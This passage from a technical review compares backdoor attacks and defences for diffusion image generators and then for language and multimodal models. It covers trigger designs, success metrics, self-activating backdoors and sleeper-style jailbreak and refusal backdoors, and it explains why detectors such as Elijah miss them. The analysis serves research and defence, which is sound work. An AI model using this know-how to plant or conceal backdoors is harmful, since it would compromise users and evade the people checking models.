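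EvilEdit and BadT2I have a harder task because they must change one animal while the rest of the prompt still affects the picture, and some of those words suggest a dog. In "a dog catching a frisbee in the park", for example, "frisbee" and "park" both make a dog more likely. The success rate doesn't adjust for this difficulty.

Textual inversion falls between these extremes. Its new vector is learned from a few photographs, so it may encode their backgrounds and composition as well as the animal. That would explain why it displaces more than two thirds of the other content.

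Scoring with the ViT also favours attacks that discard the scene. If GPT-4o accepts every picture that the ViT accepts, then the ViT accepts 99% of GPT-4o's successes for Rickrolling, 86% for textual inversion, 84% for DreamBooth, 62% for BadT2I and 61% for EvilEdit. The attacks' preservation rates rise in the same order. This is probably because the ViT gives each picture only one label. It may label a picture of a cat beside a man on a bicycle "bicycle", but a picture of a cat alone contains little else to name.

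The choice of scorer even changes the ranking. EvilEdit scores 10 points higher than DreamBooth with GPT-4o as the scorer and 6 points lower with the ViT. With 1,000 pictures per attack, both gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

### A score that counts both

A high preservation rate can also mislead, because a failed attack leaves the prompt's other content alone. A backdoor that did nothing at all would have a success rate of about zero and an excellent preservation rate. The published preservation rate mixes two kinds of picture:

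```
PSR = ASR·P_hit + (1 − ASR)·P_miss
```

P_hit is the average share of the other content that appears when the attack succeeds, and P_miss is the share when it fails. Rearranging gives a combined score, in which failed pictures count as zero:

```
ASR·P_hit = PSR − (1 − ASR)·P_miss
```

P_miss isn't published, but the accuracy score can stand in for it, because a picture on which the trigger had no effect should be about as faithful as one made without the trigger. For EvilEdit, this gives 0.853 − 0.389 × 0.830, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 32% for BadT2I, 26% for DreamBooth, 21% for textual inversion and 3% for Rickrolling. Rickrolling comes last despite having the highest success rate, and BadT2I comes second despite having the lowest.

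Accuracy is an imperfect substitute because its questions cover the dog, while the preservation questions don't. Raising P_miss to 92% for every attack lowers EvilEdit's score to about 49% and BadT2I's to 27%. These two still rank first and second, but DreamBooth falls behind textual inversion.

The combined score is the right one if the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. The picture must then still match the rest of the prompt, because a user who asked for a family with a dog will notice a picture of a solitary cat. Rickrolling works very well for an attacker who wants to show everyone the same propaganda picture, since the rest of the prompt doesn't matter for that purpose.

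The results also suggest that more control over training doesn't guarantee a better attack. EvilEdit edits the weights by formula and uses no training pictures, yet it beats BadT2I, which retrains the denoiser, by 21 points on success and by a small margin of three points on preservation.

### Patches and styles need no trade-off

BadT2I's success rate depends heavily on its target. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it reached 99.6% for a patch, 91.3% for a style and 40.3% for the cat. Its preservation rate was also lowest for the cat, at 82.2%, compared with 89.7% for the patch and 90.7% for the style.

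The trade-off between success and preservation is thus mainly a problem for attacks that replace objects. A patch covers one corner and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, and a black and white photo can still contain everything in the prompt, but a cat has to replace something named in the prompt.

Style attacks on the text encoder do show some trade-off between success and preservation. Rickrolling's attribute version had a success rate of 96.3% and a preservation rate of 65.9%, which is five points higher than BadT2I on success but 25 points lower on preservation. One reason may be that Rickrolling trains the encoder to drop the word that contains the trigger. In a short prompt, losing one noun can remove a quarter or a third of the content covered by GPT-4o's questions.

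Failed pictures barely affect these comparisons because there are few of them. The combined score is about 83% for BadT2I's style attack and 63% for Rickrolling's.

### BiBadDiff on realistic prompts

BiBadDiff, the one attack that only poisons the training data, had a success rate of 34.1% in the benchmark. Lin and colleagues link this rate to their more realistic prompts. The attack's captions name only one class because it copies the method used on classifiers, so there is little reason to expect the generator to respond in the same way to a sentence about several people and objects.

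That explanation is plausible, but BiBadDiff's other two scores suggest a more basic failure. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger was 19.5%, while most of the other backdoored models scored between 83% and 86%. Its preservation rate was 25.7%. The model had largely lost the ability to follow ordinary prompts, so the 34.1% doesn't measure a working backdoor in an otherwise normal generator. Narrow captions could have caused this too, if training the model to draw single classes made it lose the ability to draw scenes.

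A fairer test would train BiBadDiff on poisoned pictures with full captions. This would also be closer to the real threat, since attackers who plant pictures on the web usually hope to reach a large and varied training set. The benchmark's result shows that the published recipe transfers badly to realistic prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about planted data in general.

### TrojDiff's missing precision

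For a fixed target picture, TrojDiff had an average pixel error of 0.07 in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues measured 0.000010 to 0.000058 in their own tests on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger and sampler. The benchmark's error is about 1,200 to 7,000 times as large.

Pixel scaling can't account for this. Lin and colleagues don't state their scale, but switching between the two usual scales changes the error only by a factor of four. An error of 0.07 would mean a near-perfect copy only on the raw scale from 0 to 255, and the errors that other papers report for failed attacks are far too small for that scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.07 means a typical deviation of 67 brightness levels, which is easily visible.

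TrojDiff's error could also be an average of perfect copies and complete misses. In Chou and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean models had errors of 0.106 to 0.338, depending on the target. If TrojDiff's misses had errors in that range, between a fifth and two thirds of its outputs would have missed the target.

The poison rate is a possible cause, but probably not the main one. Chen and colleagues seem to have used one copy of the target for every ten clean images, or about 9% of the total. A benchmark run at 5% or 10% would use a similar rate. The rate would have to be much lower to have this large an effect by itself, since a single fixed picture is the easiest kind of target to learn.

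Training length is a better candidate. Chen and colleagues trained TrojDiff for 100,000 steps, and when they trained for only 20,000, the attack never succeeded. BadDiffusion and its successors are usually fine-tuned for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, or about 19,500 steps at 128 images per step. If TrojDiff received the same fine-tuning as the other noise attacks, it had only a fifth of its original training, close to the length at which it had failed before. A model may learn a fixed picture sooner than a class, which would fit a partial success.

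The sampler could also matter, because a small mismatch between TrojDiff's altered sampler and its training would leave traces of the trigger in every picture. The benchmark's output images could show which explanation is right. Too little training should produce a mixture of good copies and ordinary pictures, whereas a faulty sampler should produce the right picture with traces of the trigger over it. Rerunning the attack with 100,000 training steps would be a simple way to test whether too little training is the cause.

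### Original and rerun rates side by side

The next table compares the benchmark with earlier results. Struppek and colleagues published no success rates for Rickrolling, so its earlier rates come from *Tuning Just Enough*:

| Attack | Target in the benchmark | Earlier result | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDiff | Fixed picture | Error of 0.000010 to 0.000058 | Error of 0.07 |
| Rickrolling | Whole prompt replaced, cat | 98% | 96.8% |
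| Rickrolling | Style | 98% | 96.3% |
| Textual inversion | Dog becomes cat | 99% to 100% | 88.7% |
| DreamBooth | Dog becomes cat | 44% to 100% | 51.3% |
| BadT2I | Patch | 89% to 99% | 99.6% |
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 66% | 40.3% |
| BadT2I | Style | 60% to 76% | 91.3% |

Rickrolling's success rates agree most closely between the two tests, even though the tests used different scorers and prompts. This is probably because the encoder replaces the prompt, so the original wording hardly matters, and because almost any scorer can recognise a lone cat.

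Textual inversion scored about 11 points lower, which is unsurprising because the prompts were more varied than the single short sentence Huang and colleagues used. The preservation rate is the more important addition. Their sentence contained nothing else to preserve, so their 99% result could not show that the attack removes most of a longer prompt.

DreamBooth's 51.3% is within its original range, but that range is so wide that almost any result would be. The benchmark confirms that DreamBooth damages the model, though less severely than in Huang and colleagues' tests. The model's accuracy without the trigger was 71% in the benchmark, while in their tests it often drew the right object less than half of the time.

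BadT2I's success rate rose in some tests and fell in others. For dogs and cats, it fell from 65.8% to 40.3%. The scorer is unlikely to explain this drop, because GPT-4o counts pictures with both animals as successes and so should give a rate at least as high as the original classifier's. The prompts or the retrained model are more likely causes.

BadT2I scored 91.3% for styles, higher than in its own paper. Zhai and colleagues reported 75.7% for black and white photos, the style in the example question for GPT-4o. Their classifier made too few errors to explain the difference. The new model may have learned the style better, or GPT-4o may have accepted faded pictures that the classifier rejected. Scoring the same pictures with both GPT-4o and the classifier would show which.

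These comparisons don't justify lowering all published rates. Two of the eight results changed by less than two points, one rose by at least 15, and others fell, with drops ranging from 10 points to a complete loss of precision.

### A second base model changes the results

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model, and the benchmark's own results on version 2.0 show how much depends on it. AlphaNeural's copy lists both sets of scores:

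| Attack and target | Success, 1.5 | Success, 2.0 | Preservation, 1.5 | Preservation, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, cat | 96.8% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Textual inversion, cat | 88.7% | 67.7% | 30.3% | 67.1% |
| EvilEdit, cat | 61.1% | 52.6% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| DreamBooth, cat | 51.3% | 4.4% | 60.2% | 63.9% |
| BadT2I, cat | 40.3% | 8.3% | 82.2% | 92.0% |
| BadT2I, patch | 99.6% | 67.7% | 89.7% | 67.1% |
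| Rickrolling, style | 96.3% | 95.5% | 65.9% | 62.9% |
| BadT2I, style | 91.3% | 89.8% | 90.7% | 91.3% |

DreamBooth and BadT2I's cat attack, which both train the denoiser to draw a different object, almost stopped working on version 2.0. Rickrolling and EvilEdit don't train the denoiser, and they lost only 13 and 9 points. But training the denoiser can't be the whole problem, because BadT2I's style attack also does this and its results barely changed. Replacing an object seems to take more training than adding a style, and an amount of training that was barely enough for version 1.5 may have been too little for 2.0.

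BadT2I's cat backdoor also shows why preservation rates are hard to interpret without success rates. Its preservation rate on version 2.0 is the highest in the table, at 92%, because the attack nearly always fails and leaves an ordinary picture of a dog. DreamBooth fails even more often, but its preservation rate is only 64%. Its accuracy without the trigger is 71%, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning rather than from a successful backdoor.

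Some of the scores for version 2.0 need checking. Textual inversion and BadT2I's patch attack have the same success rate (67.7%) and the same preservation rate (67.09%). Two unrelated attacks are very unlikely to match on both, so one row is probably a copy of the other. It isn't clear which row is the copy, because both differ greatly from the same attacks' results on version 1.5. EvilEdit's accuracy and preservation rate are also identical, at 76.60%, which may be another error. The collapse of DreamBooth and BadT2I's cat attack doesn't depend on any of these figures.

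The attacks rank differently on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, so these results are a poor guide to how the attacks would rank on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, whose designs differ much more.

### One target, default settings and an automatic judge

Using a single target for each type makes the comparison fair but narrow. Dogs and cats are similar in size and shape and appear in similar places, which could help an attack that must fit the new object into the old scene. The similarity could also hinder an attack if the denoiser easily reverts from a cat to a dog. The attacks might rank differently if the dog were replaced with a cup or a car. DreamBooth's original results varied by 55 points across five targets with the same trigger phrase, so the result for a single pair can be far from an attack's average.

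The default settings raise a different problem because each attack's inventors chose them for their own models and goals. Rickrolling has a weight that balances the backdoor against utility, EvilEdit has a similar one, and BadT2I can train for longer. Each attack could therefore produce a range of results, but the benchmark reports only one. An attack with low success might simply have conservative default settings. Comparing success rates at equal accuracy and equal preservation would remove much of this doubt, but it would require training many more models.

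Generating more pictures from the same model wouldn't help with this, or with differences between training runs. The rates suggest a sample of 1,000 pictures, which is enough to measure one backdoored model precisely. But fixed-image attacks near their threshold can differ greatly from run to run, and BadT2I's rate, reported as 40.3%, could vary as much. Training several models per attack with different random seeds would show whether a gap such as the one between DreamBooth and BadT2I is reliable.

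GPT-4o's mistakes limit some of the scores. Most of the backdoored models reach only about 84% accuracy on version 1.5, which could mean that the generator omits about a sixth of the prompt, that GPT-4o misses things, or both. EvilEdit's preservation rate of 85.3% is therefore probably close to the best possible. Differences of a point or two in accuracy, such as EvilEdit's 83.0% against textual inversion's 84.3%, mean little.

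GPT-4o's mistakes are less of a concern when the backdoor's target is a cat, because a clean model is unlikely to draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. A low rate such as BadT2I's 8.3% may still include some false alarms. People could check a few hundred pictures for each attack to measure how often GPT-4o is wrong. AlphaNeural's copy describes a release that includes the backdoored models and GPT-4o's evaluation logs, so other researchers can run this check without repeating the training.

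## What remains of the rate under defences and in use

The benchmark's main success rates, like most in the literature, are measured with the trigger intact and no defence in place. A defender can change the sampler, search the model for a backdoor or alter the prompt. If the trigger has to be in the starting noise, the attacker also has to get it onto the user's machine.

### Clipping during sampling

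Chou and colleagues found by accident that a small change to the sampler weakens BadDiffusion. At every step, the denoiser's noise estimate implies a finished image:

```
x̂_0 = (x_t − sqrt(1 − ā_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / sqrt(ā_t)
```

Pixel values in a real image lie between −1 and 1, so the altered sampler cuts off anything in x̂_0 outside this range before it computes the next step. The user needs no training data and doesn't have to know whether the model has a backdoor. These are the pixel errors on CIFAR-10 with the grey box as trigger:

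| Poison rate | Corner square, no clipping | Corner square, clipping | Hat, no clipping | Hat, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.158 | 0.124 |
| 20% | 0.00015 | 0.050 | 0.000012 | 0.109 |
| 50% | 0.000020 | 0.039 | 0.000015 | 0.101 |
| 70% | 0.0000064 | 0.027 | 0.0000083 | 0.096 |

At a 20% poison rate, clipping multiplies the error for the hat target by about 9,000, while the FID stays at 8.9. The defence takes little compute and causes almost no loss of utility.

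However, the backdoor doesn't disappear entirely. At a 20% poison rate, the structural similarity to the target is still 0.33 for the corner square and 0.28 for the hat, compared with 0.07 and 0.03 for a clean model with clipping. If every output either copies the target or misses it completely, about a quarter of the images still show the target. At a 70% poison rate, the same estimate gives 56% for the corner square and 33% for the hat. These shares are rough, since some outputs may only partly resemble the target, but "weakened" seems a better description than Chou and colleagues' "ineffective".

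BadDiffusion conjectures that clipping reduces the trigger's influence and steers the model back to normal generation, but leaves the details to later work. Its formulas suggest a more specific explanation. The denoiser predicts only about half of the trigger as noise, so the other half ends up in x̂_0, where division by sqrt(ā_t) magnifies it. At step 1,000, x̂_0 contains the trigger at nearly 80 times its strength. The normal sampler needs this magnified value to remove the trigger gradually. Clipping limits it to 1, and the denoiser then receives mixtures that were not in its training data. In ordinary generation, x̂_0 should stay close to the permitted range, which would explain why the FID hardly changes.

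If this explanation is right, the result depends on BadDiffusion's formulas and may not hold for other attacks. Chou and colleagues warn that clipping may fail against an attacker who plans for it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Users can't find out from clipping whether their model has a backdoor. Chou and colleagues tried to detect backdoors with adversarial neuron pruning, a method for classifiers that disturbs a model's weights until the hidden target appears. The method was unstable, and a defender who doesn't know the target can't tell when to stop. In one run at a 20% poison rate, the error of the reconstructed target fell to 0.031 by the third epoch and then jumped to 0.106, apparently because the reconstruction had collapsed to a black image.

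Later defences search for the trigger instead. They keep the model fixed and adjust a pattern added to the starting noise until it behaves like a trigger. They differ in the criterion they use to identify one.

Elijah, the first of these defences, uses the shift that a trigger causes in the noise. In a backdoored model, this shift persists from step to step until the target emerges, so Elijah searches for a pattern that causes a persistent shift. It then generates images with the pattern and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. If they are, Elijah fine-tunes the model so that the pattern no longer causes the shift, while preserving how the model behaves on ordinary noise.

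TERD first estimates the trigger from random noise, then refines the estimate by running several sampler steps. It then measures how far noise with the reconstructed trigger differs from ordinary noise. A large difference suggests the model has a backdoor. TERD can also use the reconstructed trigger to screen individual inputs. PureDiffusion, a defence by Truong and Le, has the same two stages, reconstruction and detection.

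Diff-Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the outputs less varied. Jiang and colleagues pass the generated images through an image encoder and minimise

```
L_sim = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of images)
```

together with the entropy penalty that rules out black images and random noise. Once Diff-Cleanse has found a backdoor, it deletes the channels of the network that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, typically 1% to 2% of them, and repairs the damage with some fine-tuning. This repair works even without real photographs, because the defender can use images from the compromised model.

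Jiang and colleagues tested Diff-Cleanse on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, covering BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion with many settings. They report a detection accuracy close to 100% and a backdoor effect close to zero after repair. Calling every model backdoored would have been right 53% of the time, so the detector clearly can tell backdoored models from clean ones. But detection relies on outputs being nearly the same, so a backdoor that produces a fixed picture should be easier to detect than one that produces a varied class such as horses.

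### Why Elijah's detection rates disagree

An, Chou and colleagues, who introduced Elijah in 2024, reported an accuracy close to 100% on hundreds of models. Truong and Le got a very different result when they tested three detectors against VillanDiffusion:

| Detector | Accuracy | Share of backdoored cases detected | Distance from the true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 32.2% | 14.8% | 38.0 |
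| TERD | 90.8% | 86.2% | 27.9 |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 24.1 |

VillanDiffusion is one of the attacks Elijah was meant to handle, so Truong and Le tested Elijah within its intended range. Elijah seems to have gone wrong in reconstructing the trigger. Its reconstructed triggers were the furthest from the real one (last column), and no later stage can make up for a bad reconstruction.

The settings could account for much of the gap. An and colleagues covered three kinds of diffusion model and 13 samplers, so their result is an average over many conditions. Truong and Le apparently used only one trigger, a stop sign, and one target, a hat. Their main text doesn't give the number of models, the poison rate in this test or the settings they used for Elijah. Poor settings could ruin the reconstruction, as they can with adversarial neuron pruning.

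The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. If half of the cases were clean, an accuracy of 32.2% would mean that Elijah raised a false alarm on about half of the clean cases, as well as missing most of the backdoors. Truong and Le report that some newer triggers escape all three detectors, with an accuracy of exactly 0%. That is possible only if the detectors also misjudged every clean case or if these tests included no clean cases. The detected share of 14.8% is therefore more informative than the accuracy.

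Jiang and colleagues support the low figure, reporting that Elijah failed to identify backdoors effectively in their experiments. However, they were introducing a competing defence, as were Truong and Le, whose PureDiffusion came first in the comparison. An's co-authors included Chou, Chen and Ho, who invented VillanDiffusion, so the team knew both the attack and the defence well and would have had less trouble choosing suitable settings than later users. The near-perfect rate probably describes Elijah under good conditions, and a defender who downloads an unknown model should expect a lower one.

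### Attention maps and altered prompts

T2IShield detects text triggers by examining the model's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each location in the picture draws on each word of the prompt. These maps normally differ from word to word, but with some backdoors, a trigger in the prompt makes them all look much the same. T2IShield uses this similarity to flag the prompt and find the trigger word, then edits the model so that the trigger has the same meaning as empty text.

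Lin and colleagues found this sign for only some kinds of target. The maps were alike for VillanDiffusion's text version, which returns a fixed cat picture, but remained distinct for EvilEdit, which replaces a dog with a cat. This makes sense because a fixed picture is unrelated to the other words in the prompt, whereas EvilEdit lets those words affect the image as usual. EvilEdit's preservation rate of 85% in the benchmark fits this explanation. An attack that preserves more of the scene is therefore probably harder for T2IShield to detect.

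Lin and colleagues suggest a finer test that checks whether the region for "dog" contains a dog. This could expose EvilEdit, but the defender would need a reliable way to recognise what is in each region. The comparison consists of example maps, so it gives no detection rate for either attack.

Another defence changes every prompt slightly before the text encoder receives it. Chew and colleagues proposed this in 2024, with four kinds of change:

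- replacing words with synonyms
- translating the prompt from English into Spanish
- replacing foreign characters with the Latin letters they resemble
- deleting, swapping or inserting characters at random

The third change should remove Rickrolling's trigger, a Cyrillic "o", by turning it back into a Latin letter, and the success rate should then fall from about 97% to the clean-model rate. It has no effect on an ordinary phrase such as "latte coffee", for which a synonym or a translation is more promising.

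Random edits disable long triggers more often than short ones. If the defence alters each character with a probability of 5%, and any alteration disables the trigger, a trigger of n characters survives with probability 0.95ⁿ. A single character survives 95% of the time, and the 12 characters of "latte coffee" survive 54% of the time. An undefended success rate of 100% would fall to these values, plus the share of outputs counted as successes even though the trigger was disabled. Editing more characters would lower the rate further but also damage the rest of the prompt.

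Rewording the prompt may also fail if the backdoor responds to meaning. BadT2I's model drew a kitten even for "puppy", so replacing "dog" with a synonym may not help if the trigger survives. None of these changes helps if the attacker controls the software and can insert the trigger after the defence has run.

In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues tested Elijah and TERD against the noise attacks, and T2IShield and altered prompts against the text attacks. For each defence, they measured how the attack's usual scores changed. This is more useful than a detection rate alone, because a defence that lowers the success rate may also lower the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts. The effect of a drop also depends on the starting rate, so losing 35 percentage points would nearly eliminate BadT2I's cat attack, but Rickrolling's would still work more than half the time.

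### Can the trigger reach the model?

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, raise a more basic objection to triggers in the starting noise. When users run a downloaded model on their own machines, the noise is also drawn there, and the attacker can't change it. Aiken and colleagues therefore see little practical value in such an attack, no matter how faint the trigger is or how close its success rate is to 100%.

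Truong and Le defend the usual scenario by noting that a compromised model can reach its victims in many ways. The attacker might publish it on a platform like Hugging Face, work inside the company that trains it, or offer fine-tuning as a service. None of these routes explains how the trigger would get onto the user's machine too. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this either when they warn that a company could "inadvertently" produce harmful content with a backdoored model, even though random noise practically never contains a large trigger.

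Chou and colleagues' inpainting attack is more practical, because anyone can upload a picture with the trigger to a website that restores damaged photographs, without needing access to the machine.

The objection is therefore strong when a private user generates images from random noise and weaker when a service accepts images from strangers. It hardly applies to text triggers made of common words, because users may type those words themselves.

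### Backdoors that activate by themselves

Aiken and colleagues designed their own attack for a user who would supply a trigger without being persuaded to. This user downloads a model to generate extra training pictures for a classifier, such as one that reads traffic signs. The model occasionally puts a mark on pictures of one class, and a classifier trained on those pictures learns to associate the mark with that class. The attacker can later use the mark to mislead the classifier. In the experiments, the mark was an 8×8-pixel magenta square, which made its appearances easy to count.

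No one adds a trigger during generation, but the backdoor still activates when ordinary noise happens to resemble the small trigger pattern used in training. This happens more often with smaller triggers. If the backdoor activates when the noise in a box averages 0.2 above its usual level, a 14×14 box with three colours would activate it in roughly one in a million images, and a 4×4 box in about 8%. In one of Aiken and colleagues' tests on German traffic signs, a 4×4 trigger activated by chance in about 15% of images and an 8×8 trigger in about 1%.

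Success here has two stages. The self-activation rate is the share of pictures of the affected class that carry the mark when the noise is ordinary. The downstream success rate is the share of marked test pictures that the new classifier gets wrong in the way the attacker wants. The experiments used CIFAR-10, the German signs (GTSRB) and CALISA, a new collection of Canadian and US signs. In the "one class" attack, a request for one class gives a marked picture of another. In "same class", the picture shows the right class and has the mark, and in "all classes", it may show any class:

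| Data | Attack | Self-activation, DDPM | Self-activation, DDIM | Downstream success, DDPM | Downstream success, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One class | 28.5% | 18.0% | 90.6% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same class | 8.8% | 10.2% | 96.5% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | All classes | 15.0% | 11.7% | 95.0% | 69.4% |
| GTSRB | One class | 22.3% | 21.9% | 80.3% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB | Same class | 11.5% | 10.9% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
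| GTSRB | All classes | 6.2% | 7.8% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| CALISA | One class | 2.7% | 3.9% | 100% | 53.8% |
| CALISA | Same class | 11.7% | 13.3% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| CALISA | All classes | 18.4% | 14.8% | 86.9% | 96.5% |

A self-activation rate of 10% would be low by the standards of the earlier tables, but here it can be enough to backdoor a downstream classifier. For CALISA, Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of 40 classes. At a self-activation rate of 2.7%, about 27 of the 40,000 pictures had the mark, and the classifier then failed on every marked test picture included in the count. Without a backdoor, the downstream rates were between 0.7% and 11.6%.

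The usual success rate, measured on triggered noise, would be misleading for this attack, because what matters to a user who never supplies the trigger is how often the backdoor activates by itself. For the "one class" attack on CIFAR-10, the usual rate was 29.7% with DDPM and 92.2% with DDIM, but the backdoor activated by itself more often with DDPM.

The attacker seems to have only loose control over the self-activation rate, although Aiken and colleagues say the attacker determines it. With the same trigger size and timing, the "one class" attack activated in 28.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and in 2.7% on CALISA. The high downstream rates for this attack also overstate its precision. It was meant to mislead the classifier about one class only, but marked pictures of other classes fooled it too. Aiken and colleagues concede that the attack isn't yet suitable for targeting a single class.

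They also tested Elijah on these models, making 15 attempts to reconstruct the trigger for each dataset and setting. They counted an attempt as a recovery if the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor more often than ordinary noise did. With its original setting, Elijah had no recoveries in 15 attempts on CIFAR-10, 12 on CALISA and 15 on GTSRB. Doubling one weight in the search raised the number on CIFAR-10 to six. Elijah's measured success can therefore depend heavily on one setting, which makes a similar explanation for Truong and Le's 32% more plausible.

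This criterion is generous, since a useless trigger would beat the baseline about half the time by chance. The average gain is more informative, and on GTSRB it was 21 percentage points at the original setting and 60 at the higher one. The search also covers one class at a time and needs 512 pictures per attempt. With five attempts for each of the 43 German sign classes, a defender who doesn't know the affected class would have about 110,000 pictures to check. Aiken and colleagues did not test Diff-Cleanse, because they expected it to miss a backdoor with many different outputs. Their expectation is reasonable but unconfirmed.

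### After further fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own pictures, which could weaken an unsuspected backdoor. Jiang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that it may not. When they removed individual weights from a backdoored model, the backdoor often seemed gone but tended to return after fine-tuning. Removing whole channels largely prevented this. A low success rate straight after a repair is therefore not enough to call a model clean, and researchers testing a defence should report the rate again after fine-tuning.

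This result concerns models that a defender had already pruned, with triggers in the starting noise, so it doesn't give a survival rate for an intact backdoor. That rate probably depends on how long the user trains and how different the new pictures are. For text triggers, it also depends on which part of the model contains the backdoor. Many users fine-tune only the denoiser of Stable Diffusion, which leaves a backdoor in the text encoder unchanged. The backdoor would keep working as long as the fine-tuned denoiser could still draw the target. A backdoor in the denoiser would be more exposed, because the training changes the weights that contain it.

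## Success rates in language models, multimodal models and GANs

Success rates vary as widely for backdoored text generators as for image generators, and for many of the same reasons. One cause is how frequently the target appears without the trigger, which is easier to see in text because researchers often report it.

### When the target appears anyway

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, put text backdoors into 14 multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text and answer in text. There were four triggers and four targets:

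- refusing an ordinary request
- answering in a negative tone
- complying with a harmful request that the model should refuse, known as jailbreaking
- giving a fixed label in a sentiment test, where the model says whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative

They tested the models with text alone and then with a plain black picture attached. The ranges cover all models and triggers:

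| Target | Text only, with trigger | Text only, without | Black picture, with trigger | Black picture, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 97% to 100% | 0% to 27% | 40% to 100% | 2% to 47% |
| Negative tone | 97% to 100% | 0% to 83% | 3% to 100% | 1% to 100% |
| Jailbreaking | 59% to 92% | 0% to 74% | 26% to 88% | 2% to 83% |
| Fixed label | 99.5% to 100% | 41% to 90% | 70% to 100% | 47% to 99.5% |

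The fixed label shows why a success rate needs the rate without the trigger beside it. The test has only two possible answers, so even a model that labels every sentence correctly gives the target about half the time. If the trigger never turns a target answer into the other one, the share of the remaining answers that it changes is

```
(rate with trigger − rate without) / (1 − rate without)
```

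If the success rate were 75% with the trigger and 50% without it, the backdoor would have changed only half of the answers it needed to change. Testing only sentences whose correct label isn't the target would avoid this problem.

Adding the black picture changed many of the rates, even though it contains no useful information. For the smallest InternVL-3 model and one of the triggers, the jailbreaking success rate rose from 74% to 88% with the trigger and from 7% to 83% without it. The trigger therefore added 67 points in the text-only test but only five with the picture. The fine-tuning used no pictures, so the model may not have learned to keep refusing harmful requests when one is present.

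In the text-only test, the largest backdoored InternVL-3 model refused at most 2% of requests that had no trigger. When it was given ordinary photographs with the prompt "Describe the image", it refused every time, whichever of the four triggers it had been trained on. A user would notice this at once. Wang and colleagues excluded such cases from their analysis of these photographs, along with models that gave empty or non-English answers. In total, they excluded 26 of 208 combinations of model, trigger and target.

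### Using a picture to activate a text backdoor

These experiments mainly aimed to activate a text backdoor through a picture. A multimodal model converts the picture into vectors, and in most of these models the language model processes them together with the vectors for the words. An attacker who knows the weights can search for small changes to the picture that make some of its vectors resemble those of the trigger, so that the user's text doesn't need to contain the trigger.

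Wang and colleagues score this with a relative measure. If the picture raises the success rate, the score is

```
(rate with picture trigger − rate without trigger)
/ (rate with text trigger − rate without trigger)
```

A score of 1 means that the picture works as well as the text trigger. The score can be high simply because the text trigger works badly. For one jailbreaking backdoor in the smaller Qwen-2-VL model, the success rates with a black picture were 42% without a trigger, 63% with the text trigger and 81% with the picture trigger. That gives a score of 1.9, although about half of the successful jailbreaks with the picture trigger would probably have happened without a trigger.

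The results also depended on the trigger. In the smaller Gemma-3 model, the picture version of one trigger raised refusals from 5% to 100%, while another raised them only from 3.5% to 6.5%. In LLaMA-3.2, which keeps picture and text vectors separate and connects them through cross-attention, black pictures with a trigger changed the rates by less than four points. This supports the explanation that the attack relies on mixing the two kinds of vector, though the evidence comes from only one model.

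These tests seem to have placed the trigger's vectors directly among the picture's. Finding an actual picture that produces such vectors is harder. In a separate test with 100 photographs per model, the search for such a picture succeeded for 100, 83, 48, 4 and 4 photographs in five of the backdoored models, and for none in the other three. The scores from the first tests are therefore closer to an upper limit for an attacker who can only supply a picture.

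### Five ways to place the trigger

The triggers and targets come from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares eight attacks on text-only models. Five of the attacks train the model on poisoned examples and differ mainly in the trigger. BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place, VPI starts the prompt with "Discussing OpenAI", and Sleeper starts it with "Current year: 2024". MTBA uses one of these three at a time, and CTBA uses all three together.

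The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a chat model with seven billion parameters. In each cell, the first number is the rate with the trigger and the second is the rate without it:

| Attack | Fixed label | Changed tone | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 53.7% / 52.2% | 1.5% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.3% | 26.3% / 21.1% |
| BadNets | 100% / 56.2% | 65.0% / 3.4% | 94.5% / 2.5% | 87.9% / 35.4% |
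| VPI | 95.5% / 63.0% | 13.8% / 1.7% | 99.0% / 0.5% | 81.8% / 38.4% |
| Sleeper | 98.8% / 61.4% | 5.1% / 1.7% | 54.9% / 0.7% | 82.8% / 32.3% |
| MTBA | 87.5% / 52.1% | 18.6% / 3.3% | 89.9% / 2.6% | 83.8% / 36.4% |
| CTBA | 98.9% / 60.1% | 63.3% / 0.1% | 82.2% / 0.5% | 84.9% / 27.3% |

As with image generators, the target behaviour affects the success rate at least as much as the attack does. Sleeper's success rate ranges from 5% for a changed tone to 99% for a fixed label. Li and colleagues suspect that a number like "2024" isn't distinctive enough for a large model to associate with a behaviour. But the same trigger produced refusals 93% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, so the model can clearly detect it.

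The later multimodal experiments make that explanation even less likely. With the Sleeper trigger and text alone, all 14 models answered in a negative tone at least 99.5% of the time. One of them is built on a version of Mistral-7B, for which Li and colleagues had measured a rate of only 9%. Wang and colleagues took their criteria for success from the benchmark, so scoring is unlikely to explain the difference. Training is a more likely cause. A low rate in the benchmark may therefore mean that the model needed more or different training, not that the trigger was weak.

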